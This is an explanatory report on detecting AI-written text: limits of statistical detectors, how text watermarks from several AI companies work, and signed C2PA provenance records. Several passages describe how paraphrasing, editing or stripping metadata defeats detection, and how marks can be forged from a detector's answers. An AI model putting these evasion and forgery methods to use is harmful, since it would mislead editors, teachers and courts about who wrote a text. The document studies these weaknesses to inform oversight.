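If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would then catch at most 20.5% of AI texts.

The formula holds for any two sources of text, but the prediction that detection will fail also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with evidence from small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and from GPT-2 models whose vocabulary they had reduced to five categories. They acknowledge that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult.

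A detector's results set a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. If Pangram 4.1 catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for the kinds of text in those datasets. By this measure, three years of much better models have not brought ordinary AI prose close to human prose. The theorem does not rule this out, but the persistent gap is strong evidence, at least so far, against the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve.

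A detector's score is weaker evidence when people try to avoid detection, because they can alter the AI text. Results vary widely for software that rewrites text for this purpose. The detector Pangram missed at most 5% of rewritten texts in any genre that Jabarian and Imas tested. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a later version of Pangram missed over 96% of texts rewritten with a different tool. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

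In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector can use more than one sample. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6 for a single sample but rises quickly towards 1 as samples from the same source accumulate. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also calls the conclusion drawn from the original limit pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts.

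The two results are compatible because the first limits how much one sample can reveal, while the second describes how quickly the evidence grows with more samples. The basic version of the second result assumes that the samples are independent and that all of them come from a person or all from a machine, which suits Chakraborty and colleagues' example of a social media account that may be a bot. They extend the result to related samples, but this generally requires collecting more of them. A teacher with one essay has only a few dozen related sentences, and the student may have written half of them.

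Real detectors also don't always get more reliable as texts get longer. In July 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer was accused of using AI in an old post. He reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that the detector Pangram labelled a 300-word section 100% AI-written, but labelled the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, 100% human. He says no AI was involved.

### When a person and a model both wrote the text

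Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, suspect that researchers disagree about detection less over technical matters than over how they assume people use the tools. They point out that the field has no agreed definition of AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem. Their datasets count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, and the lightest edits changed a median of just 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues could not score Pangram fairly on these texts.

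Pangram's detection scores featured in two disputes in August 2026. Pangram put Ricardo Hausmann's *Financial Times* column, which he had used AI to shorten, at over 70% AI. The same month, the Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova published an opinion piece in the *San Francisco Standard* calling for the return of the SAT admissions test, and the student newspaper ran it through Pangram and got 33%. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Stankova said she had used AI only to edit. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) notes that Hausmann broke his newspaper's rule and Stankova broke none, because the *Standard* allows AI assistance as long as a person stands behind the article. If the *Financial Times* and the *Standard* had swapped rules, the 33% piece would have been the violation. The scores were the same kind of evidence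 in both cases, but the writers' own accounts and the wording of each newspaper's policy settled the disputes.

Karr and colleagues took 642 published research abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each one or write a new one from the full article. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15. When the abstracts were polished, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram flagged about 97% of the newly written abstracts. An editor therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model drafted the text or revised it.

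Karr and colleagues describe the polishing as a stand-in for permitted editing. That is generous, because their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so it could do far more than correct grammar. Even if some of those flags were deserved, nobody can tell from the score how much of the thinking was the author's.

Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. This gives little support to Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that a strict policy cap would let people use AI for light editing with little risk of being flagged. Counting Pangram's "mixed" label as AI made false positives much more common in the admissions study.

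A more promising approach is to judge the ideas separately from the prose. Desai and colleagues asked models who had come up with a text's claims, events and organisation. When AI had written the prose but the ideas were human, as Hausmann and Stankova say of their articles, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Other models did much worse on the reverse case, stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Gemini 4 Argon recognised the ideas as a machine's only 30% of the time. This method is not yet a sound basis for disciplining a writer, but it comes closer to testing what the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion editor said mattered, which is whether the argument is really the author's.

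Mixed texts are already common. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran Pangram on economics papers and found that almost half of those on the preprint server arXiv now contain at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classifies as AI, up from almost none in 2022. These results are useful for measuring a trend, where a few errors hardly matter, but one flagged passage is weak evidence of who wrote the rest of a paper.

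Detectors are most useful for enforcing a rule about who wrote most of the words. The position-paper track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, told authors in advance that submissions must be substantially human-written. According to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), the organisers rejected the 18% of papers that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated, and asked those who had submitted another 13% how they had used AI.

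## How does a text watermark work, and what does it prove?

Watermarking needs the AI company's cooperation, which several companies now give. Google has watermarked text for some time, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral announced their own watermarks in the second half of 2026. The statistics behind these hidden patterns are sound, but they can show only whether one company's model probably chose some of the words.

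### From the secret key to the next word

A watermark changes the source of the randomness in a model's choice of tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number normally decides between them. With a watermark, the software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. The resulting numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. The software uses these numbers to choose the next token, then repeats the process for the one after it.

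The detector goes through a finished text in the same way. At each position it puts the key and the preceding tokens into the function, gets back the numbers that the software would have used, and checks whether they favour the token that is there. It doesn't need the prompt. Tokens agree with the numbers more often in marked text than in unmarked text, where they agree only by chance. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could work out afterwards from the list of moves where they came from.

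### Three ways to choose the token

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the numbers to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, with a new sorting at every step. The model gives each token a score, and the software adds a constant δ to the scores of the green tokens. This multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ before the software turns the weights into probabilities. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so if "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance and only "overcast" is green, its chance rises to 88%.

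The green list changes the model's output, though usually not by much. Suppose one token has a 99% chance of being chosen and the only alternative has a 1% chance. If only the alternative is green, its chance rises to about 7%. If only the likely token is green, the alternative's chance falls to about 0.1%. If both have the same colour, nothing changes. Averaged over the four possible colourings, the alternative's chance is about 2.3%, more than double the original 1%.

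The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method in 2022 that avoids this distortion. The pseudorandom function gives each token *i* a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the token with the highest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. Say "overcast" has a 60% chance and draws 0.5, while "grey" has a 40% chance and draws 0.7. The two values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "grey". An unlikely token needs a number very close to 1 to win. Over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probability says it should. (The quantity −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ follows an exponential distribution with rate pᵢ, and the smallest of several such quantities belongs to token *i* with probability pᵢ.)

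A watermarked model tends to choose tokens with high numbers, so Aaronson's detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text, where r is each token's number. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 where the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens. Where only one token was possible, marked text also averages 1, so that token is no evidence either way.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times, and pairs them off. In each round, the pseudorandom function gives every token a 0 or a 1. The token with the higher number advances, with ties broken at random, and the final winner goes into the text. The detector averages these 0s and 1s over the tokens in a text, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked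 text and more for marked text.

A single round between two candidates shows why the tournament can leave the probabilities alone. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one of them has probability p. If the function gives that token a 1 and the other a 0, it wins unless both draws miss it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². If the numbers are the other way round, it wins only when both candidates are that token, with probability p². The two cases are equally likely and average out at p. For a token with a 50% chance, the round moves the probability to 75% or 25%, which a detector can pick up over many tokens. For a token with a 99% chance, it moves to 99.99% or 98.01%, and there is almost nothing to find. (Matches between three or more candidates make the mark stronger, but they no longer average out.)

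### Unchanged on average

The averages for Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text are taken over all possible keys, but a company may use only one. *SimpleMark* (2026) gives the example of two equally likely outputs and two keys, one of which always produces the first output and the other always the second. The average across keys is a 50–50 split, but anyone who uses either key gets the same output every time. In a real system, the preceding words change the keyed numbers at every step, so the shifts go in different directions and a reader has nothing to notice. But a user who sends the same prompt several times might notice the repetition. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) point out in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that Aaronson's method tends to give identical answers to identical prompts, because the keyed numbers completely determine the next token.

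OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is designed to keep some of that variety. As OpenAI describes it, the system prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's own. The key selects a set, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊 [Fan], 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, gives a simple example in which the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%. OpenAI limits how much randomness the key may use up.

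| Method | Average probabilities | Still random once the key and preceding words are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | Changed | Yes |
| Aaronson's method | Unchanged | No |
| SynthID-Text, two candidates per match | Unchanged | Partly, and less with every round |
| textGrain | Unchanged | Yes, within a set budget |

textGrain pays for this variety with a fainter mark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out when detection is possible in very long texts that people have edited heavily. Suppose that in a text of n tokens the share that still carries the mark shrinks like n^(−a), and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like n^(−b). Aaronson's mark stays detectable as long as 2a + b < 1. The basic version of textGrain needs 2a + 2b < 1, which is a stricter condition whenever the model is fairly sure of its words. The loss comes from the particular construction, since the two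 researchers also built a toy scheme that keeps just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests textGrain detected a share of marked texts similar to or higher than SynthID's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that the company published no figures for that comparison. OpenAI's result and the theorem can both be true, because the theorem concerns the limit as texts get longer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, keeps Aaronson's rule but adds variety in another way, by drawing on several hidden sets of keys. It reports detecting 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

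Watermarking does not seem to make the writing worse. Anthropic reports that Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found that its Astra model's benchmark scores with and without the watermark differed by no more than repeated runs usually do.

### How much text the test needs

Each token gives only a little evidence, so the detector has to add up a lot of them. The green-list method has the simplest arithmetic. Call the number of tokens T, the number of green ones G, and the share of the vocabulary on the green list γ. In unmarked text about γT tokens will be green by luck, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that:

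z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. A passage with 120 green tokens therefore scores z = 20/7.07 ≈ 2.8. An 800-token passage with the same 60% share, or 480 green tokens, scores z = 80/14.14 ≈ 5.7. About 1 in 400 unmarked texts would score 2.8 or more, and about 1 in 100 million would score 5.7 or more. A university that ran 40,000 unmarked essays through the detector and acted on every score above 2.8 would wrongly accuse about 100 students. With a threshold of 5.7 it would probably accuse nobody wrongly, but it would miss short marked essays.

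Quadrupling the length of a text only doubles its z-score, so a watermark is hard to detect in short texts. It is also hard to detect in factual text and code, because a smaller share of the tokens is green. When a model has written "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", whether or not it is on the green list. Reaching a z-score of 4 takes 400 tokens if 60% of them are green, but 10,000 if 52% are.

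Text that leaves little choice of next token is common. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the next token in code as nearly determined, and a poster for the same paper reports that a single token has a probability above 0.5 in over 90% of language models' output distributions. Comments in a program leave more choice than the code itself, so they can carry a watermark. The EU's code of practice for AI providers allows for these limits by not calling for watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

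OpenAI's published results fit this pattern. With the false positive rate set at 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages 200 tokens long and in about 95% of those 400 tokens long. The detection rate for mathematics was substantially lower. Detection also varied by language. When OpenAI translated 500 prompts into the EU's other official languages and tested the answers, it detected the mark in 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. The company can strengthen the mark for languages where detection is weaker, and says this helps.

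### Who marks text, and who may check it

Information Age reported in August that Google already watermarks most of the text its AI systems generate. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark, SynthID, is part of the production version of Gemini and that Google has released the text method as open-source software. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector as a portal run by Google, to which anyone who wants a text checked must upload it.

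Anthropic announced its watermark on August 14. It is a version of SynthID-Text and applies worldwide, because the company had no lasting way to limit it to one region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists the whole current range of models as watermarked, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, along with models as old as Opus 3. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that must check their own Claude output.

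OpenAI followed on October 5, after adding marks to images in May and to audio in July. It marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". The company restricts its text detector more than Anthropic does. Anyone can check an image, a sound file or a PDF on OpenAI's public website, but the text detector is only for research and academic institutions that study how well such marks work and how people understand them.

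For most overseers, these access rules matter more than the mathematics. An opinion editor with a suspicious column could apply to use Anthropic's detector, but wanting to check a column would not qualify the newspaper for OpenAI's. A lecturer with a suspicious essay is in the same position. Each company has its own key, so even someone with access to every detector would have to check the text with each one separately, and a negative result from one would not rule out another company's model.

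Models with downloadable weights are a larger gap. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers controls that software and can turn the watermark off. Some researchers are trying to train the watermark into the model itself so that it would survive release, but the watermarks big companies have deployed cover only text that passes through their own systems or those of their cloud partners.

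### What a positive result proves

A match with Anthropic's key means that Claude was probably involved in producing the text at some point. A match doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. OpenAI says the same about its own detector, which reports whether it found a mark but doesn't estimate how much a person contributed.

How strongly a text is marked depends on how many of its words the model chose. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly every token in the answer has to repeat the original, so the mark can sit only in the few corrections and will often be too faint to detect. In a translation, the model chooses every word, so an author who wrote an essay in Romanian and had Claude translate it into English would get back a fully marked text, even though every idea in it was the author's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal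 new front in AI detection* raises the same problem for press officers, who may draft a release themselves and then use Claude to tidy or translate it.

The condensed column by Ricardo Hausmann would be somewhere in between. A model has many choices of wording when it shortens a long draft, so a watermark would probably have shown up. It would have been good evidence that he had broken the *Financial Times* rule, but no evidence about whether the economic argument was his or was right.

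### What a negative result leaves open

Failing to find a mark proves very little. The text may come from another company's model, an open-weight model or a model that predates the watermark. It may also be too short, too factual or too heavily edited for the detector to find the mark. According to Li's interview, OpenAI tested the effect of editing on 400-token passages. The detector caught 92% of them unedited, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after synonyms replaced 25%.

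Suppose the editor's 1,000 submissions include 200 AI texts, all from one company's marked model, and the editor has that company's detector. At a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 190 AI texts and 8 human ones. About 96% of the flags are right, and only about 1% of the unflagged texts are AI-written. At a detection rate of 17%, it flags 34 AI texts and 8 human ones. About 81% of the flags are still right, but 166 AI texts get through. An unflagged submission then has a 17% chance of being AI-written, only slightly below the 20% chance before the test.

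### Would a watermark stand up in court?

In their July study *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarks against the standards US federal courts use for scientific evidence, which include a known error rate. They used open-source versions of the green-list method, SynthID-Text, and Unigram, a variant of the green-list method that keeps the same green list throughout. For each method, they generated 30 marked texts and had a small language model reword them while keeping the meaning.

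| | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text (open-source version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected before rewording | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Marked texts missed | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| Reworded human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Detected texts that lost the mark when reworded | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |

The high miss rates on text that had not been reworded probably reflect the set-up more than watermarks in general. The models that wrote the texts were small, and 80% of the SynthID-marked texts fell into the detector's "uncertain" zone. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger robustness study by Liang and colleagues from 2025, in which SynthID detected 99.8% of unaltered marked texts. They also stress that they did not test the system Google runs, so their 80% miss rate does not show how often Google's portal would miss a Gemini answer.

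The loss after rewording is better supported, because other studies also found it. In WaterPark, SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and rewording the text once with ChatGPT brought the rate below 30% for every method tested. The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they look. All 100 rewordings in the green-list result came from the nine texts that the detector had originally caught, so they are far from 100 independent trials.

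Newer watermarks survive rewording better because they put the pattern in the meaning of sentences instead of in single tokens. In *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026), the model proposes many versions of the next sentence. A separate program turns each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method picks the version that moves the whole document furthest in a secret direction. Averaged over unaltered text and four kinds of paraphrase, SemField caught 88–90% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, against 78–82% for the best of twelve other methods. But it takes a lot of computation, since the tests allowed up to 64 candidates for every sentence, and the models tested were very small by current standards (1 to 1.7 billion parameters).

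Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that strong watermarks, which can't be erased without noticeably spoiling the text, are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that someone trying to erase the watermark can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that they can vary a good answer in a way that keeps it good often enough and can lead to the whole range of other good answers. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a news article or a student essay. They are less obviously true of work that few people can judge, such as a long technical proof.

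### Forged marks

A text can also test positive for a company's watermark when that company's model didn't write it. Luan and colleagues show that someone without the key can, under certain conditions, use a detector's answers to construct a text that tests positive. They did this with all three green-list detectors they tried. Someone could use such a text to make it look as though a particular company's model had written something false or defamatory. Tamim and Khan point out that when a developer trains a new model on marked text, the new model's output can carry traces of the mark, so a positive result may point to the wrong company.

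Companies have a reason to restrict their detectors, because a detector that anyone can query without limit helps people forge the watermark. (OpenAI instead cites the risk of missed marks and false positives.) But when a detector is restricted, outsiders have to take the company's word for the result. The company holds the key, runs the test and sees the text, and it may have an interest in the result if the text has caused a scandal.

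### Checking a result without trusting the key holder

Luan and colleagues designed a protocol, VOW, that removes much of that dependence. It is for organisations that want to check documents they already hold, such as internal reports, without showing them to the AI company.

Before it watermarks any text, the company publishes a signed record that contains a public key corresponding to the secret watermarking key and fixes the rules of the test, including the threshold for a positive result. The watermark is a green list. The organisation that wants to check a text, which the paper calls the auditor, breaks the text into pairs, each made of a token and the few tokens before it. To find out whether a pair is green, the auditor needs the pseudorandom function's output for that pair, which only the company can compute.

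The auditor can find out whether a pair is green without revealing the pair to the company or learning the company's secret key k. In outline, the auditor turns the pair into an element P of a mathematical group, raises it to a random power r to hide it, and sends the company P^r. The company raises that to the power k and returns P^(rk), along with a proof that it used the key from the published record. The auditor checks the proof, then raises P^(rk) to the power 1/r, which leaves P^k. From P^k the auditor computes a number between 0 and 1, and the pair is green if that number is below γ.

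The auditor then counts the green pairs and does the statistics alone, counting each distinct pair once because a repeated phrase is not new evidence. The company learns how many pairs there were but nothing else about the text. It can refuse to answer, but the check would catch a false answer. The auditor can give the text and the record of the exchange to a court or an outside reviewer, who can repeat the calculation without the company's help. With the threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000, VOW caught 99.4% of marked texts 200 tokens long and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones, compared with about ten expected.

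VOW works only if the AI company adopts it, and it would need some redesign to work with SynthID-Text or textGrain, which don't use green lists. Paraphrasing weakens it, as it does the other methods, and it can't stop someone from using the detector's results to forge a text. A newspaper that used VOW on a disputed column could prove to the columnist that the test was run honestly, but the columnist could still reply that the model had only translated the piece.

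## What do signed records of origin prove?

A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, of how someone made or edited the file and with what tool. It can hold much more information than a watermark. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group launched in 2021. The standard is also called C2PA, and apps show its records to users as Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) reported in February that it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

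Signed records of origin work well for a photograph that stays in its original file. But they are easy to lose, they don't show whether a picture or an article is true, and they are of little use for plain text.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, but producing it requires the private key. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check a site's identity.

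RSA, one of the signature methods that C2PA allows, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a reader computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so the standard requires a number of at least 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) in place of 33, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that size.

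### One photograph, from camera to screenshot

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, which might give its model, the location and a thumbnail of the picture. One assertion must contain a hash of the image, which ties the record to that file alone. Another must list actions, such as "created". The camera gathers the assertions into a claim, signs it and embeds the record in the JPEG.

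If the camera is online, it can also get a signed timestamp from an outside service. Without a timestamp, the record expires when its certificate does. The timestamp shows that the signature already existed while the certificate was valid.

A picture editor then crops the photograph. This changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing software makes a new record that lists the crop, adds a hash of the new version and signs with its own key. It keeps the camera's record as an "ingredient", so the history builds up with each step. (A prompt that someone gave to an AI image tool can also be an ingredient.)

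A reader's software can check only the newest hash against the file it has. The editing program checked the camera's record when adding it and recorded the result. A reader who doesn't have the original file therefore has to trust the editing program about what the photograph looked like before the crop.

The reader's software also checks the signature and the certificate. C2PA distinguishes valid records from trusted ones. A record is valid if its signature works, the signing certificate had not expired or been withdrawn, and nobody has altered the record since it was signed. Anyone can create a certificate and sign with it, so a record counts as trusted only if its certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list that the software accepts. C2PA maintains one such list, and users can add others.

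Finally, someone takes a screenshot of the flood picture and posts it. The screenshot is a new file and contains none of these records.

### Finding a lost record

A watermark or a fingerprint can sometimes lead back to the record, if someone stored a copy of it in a searchable database. An invisible watermark in the pixels can contain a reference to the stored copy, and it may survive a screenshot. Software computes a fingerprint from what the picture looks like, so nothing has to be hidden in the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. A screenshot would have nearly the same fingerprint as the original, even though their hashes would be completely different.

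That tolerance also makes a fingerprint weaker evidence than a hash, because a copy with one small detail altered could still match. C2PA's specification therefore forbids using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the exact hash check. A recovered record shows where the original came from, but to check whether the screenshot is faithful, the reader has to compare it with the record's thumbnail or, better, with the original file.

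### What a valid signature proves

A trusted signature on the flood photograph proves that someone used the camera's key to sign the record and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that there was a flood. The photographer may have been on a film set, or may have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image, and every check would still succeed. C2PA (2025) stresses that Content Credentials don't establish whether the information in them is true. The record can still help expose some false claims, such as when a signed date shows that a picture passed off as last night's flood is ten years old.

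A signed record of origin can be false if the signing device is flawed. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025, and within about a week it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The camera's own key had signed a false statement about where the picture came from, without anyone breaking the cryptography.

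Nikon suspended the service and withdrew every certificate it had issued. But common verification tools did not check for withdrawn certificates by default at the time, so the pug picture still passed until someone turned that check on. The withdrawal also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them that the credentials on pictures they had already taken were no longer valid as proof of provenance.

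A signature also doesn't necessarily identify a person. Since version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, C2PA's default trust list has been for certificates that belong to hardware and software. Information that a person types in goes into a separate group of assertions, which the specification does not attribute to the signer. Nikon's manual lists the photographer among the things its cameras can record. If the camera's owner entered the photographer's name, the signature proves only that the name was in the record when the camera signed it.

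### AI companies attach records, but platforms often drop them

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. The record holds more detail, but resizing, converting or screenshotting a file can remove it. The watermark is more likely to survive but shows little more than that the image came from OpenAI. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA, Kakao and Eleven Labs as Google's partners on SynthID, but also worries that overlapping labels could confuse people.

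OpenAI's public checker looks for both the signed record and the watermark. If it finds either one, the file was created with OpenAI's tools or exported from them. OpenAI warns on its help page that a match doesn't confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, and doesn't identify who made it. As with text, a negative result proves little, since someone may have stripped the record and damaged the watermark.

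Anthropic signs supported files that Claude produces, such as PNGs and JPEGs, and offers a free Claude Content Checker to read the signatures. A signature means that Claude processed the file. Someone who asks Claude to convert a photograph to another format could get back a file with a Claude record. An editor who read that record as "made by AI" would be wrong about who made the picture, even though the signature is genuine.

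Signed records help ordinary readers only if platforms keep and display them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a C2PA record and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the record (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to open the video's description to see. The notice called the clip "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use C2PA to label AI video.

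The *Post* tested only one clip, but a larger audit also found that most labels were missing. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

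Some labels may be missing because platforms don't show users what the records contain. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Both tests took place before the EU's transparency rules came into effect in August 2026, so platforms may do better now. At the rate Indicator measured, though, a missing label was weak evidence that a person had made the post. If a fifth of the posts in a feed were AI-made, and the platform labelled a third of those and never mislabelled human work, about 14% of the unlabelled posts would still be AI-made.

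### Why text is harder

People usually share a photograph as a file, but they often copy text out of its file. A PDF of an article can contain a provenance record, but a reader who pastes two paragraphs into an email copies the words without the record.

C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write the record as invisible characters, one for each byte, and attach them to the text. When someone copies the whole text, the record normally goes with it.

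C2PA version 2.4 offers three ways to attach a record to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software page from Encypher, a company that helped write the text rules. Publishers can use the invisible characters, put the record or a link to it in a comment block of the kind found in program code, or put either one in the header of a web page. C2PA's guidance also describes keeping records in an outside database, which suits formats that can't hold them.

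In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object to C2PA's use of invisible characters. They argue that it breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, which are meant for choosing between different forms of the preceding character. The committee has also seen earlier attempts to hide information in plain text interfere with searching and display, though Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems.

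The practical weaknesses are more serious for oversight. The invisible characters go at the end of the text, so copying a single paragraph leaves them behind. The record contains a hash of the exact wording, so if a copy editor changes one comma, the check fails until someone signs a new version. Anyone who wants to hide the use of AI can delete the characters or retype the text.

Signing text is useful for showing that a publisher issued a particular article. A newspaper could use it to disown a forgery that carries its name. But it wouldn't have helped *Science* with the story by the false Caroline Williams, because the journal could have signed that story on publication and the signature would have been valid.

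### Proving that a person did the work

Honest people could try to prove what they made themselves, instead of marking what AI made. Signed capture comes fairly close to this for photographs. In May, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations, covering two of its cameras and starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A camera's sensor records light from whatever is in front of it, so a sound signature is decent evidence that the image didn't come straight from a generator. Writing has no equivalent, because a keyboard only registers which keys someone pressed, and that person may have been copying from a chatbot on another screen.

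Writing-process logs record how someone wrote a text. Word processors save version histories, and products such as Grammarly Authorship record which passages someone typed, pasted or generated with AI. A log that shows two weeks of false starts and reordered paragraphs is useful evidence for a student whom a detector has wrongly flagged. A log like that would probably also be better evidence than a Pangram score in the dispute over whether Jonathan Alpert used AI for a *New York Times* essay.

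But logs are easy to fake. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 1,000-word AI essay takes 25 minutes, and software can type out a prepared text with pauses and corrections. Inventing two weeks of believable revisions takes more effort, though a model can supply the drafts. A log's value as evidence therefore depends on how many cheats would bother to fake one. Even a genuine log can't show where the ideas came from, since the writer may have talked the argument through with a chatbot before typing.

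Personhood credentials are meant for a different problem, the large numbers of fake accounts that AI can run. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in 2024, in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then prove to a website, without revealing a name, that a real person is behind an account.

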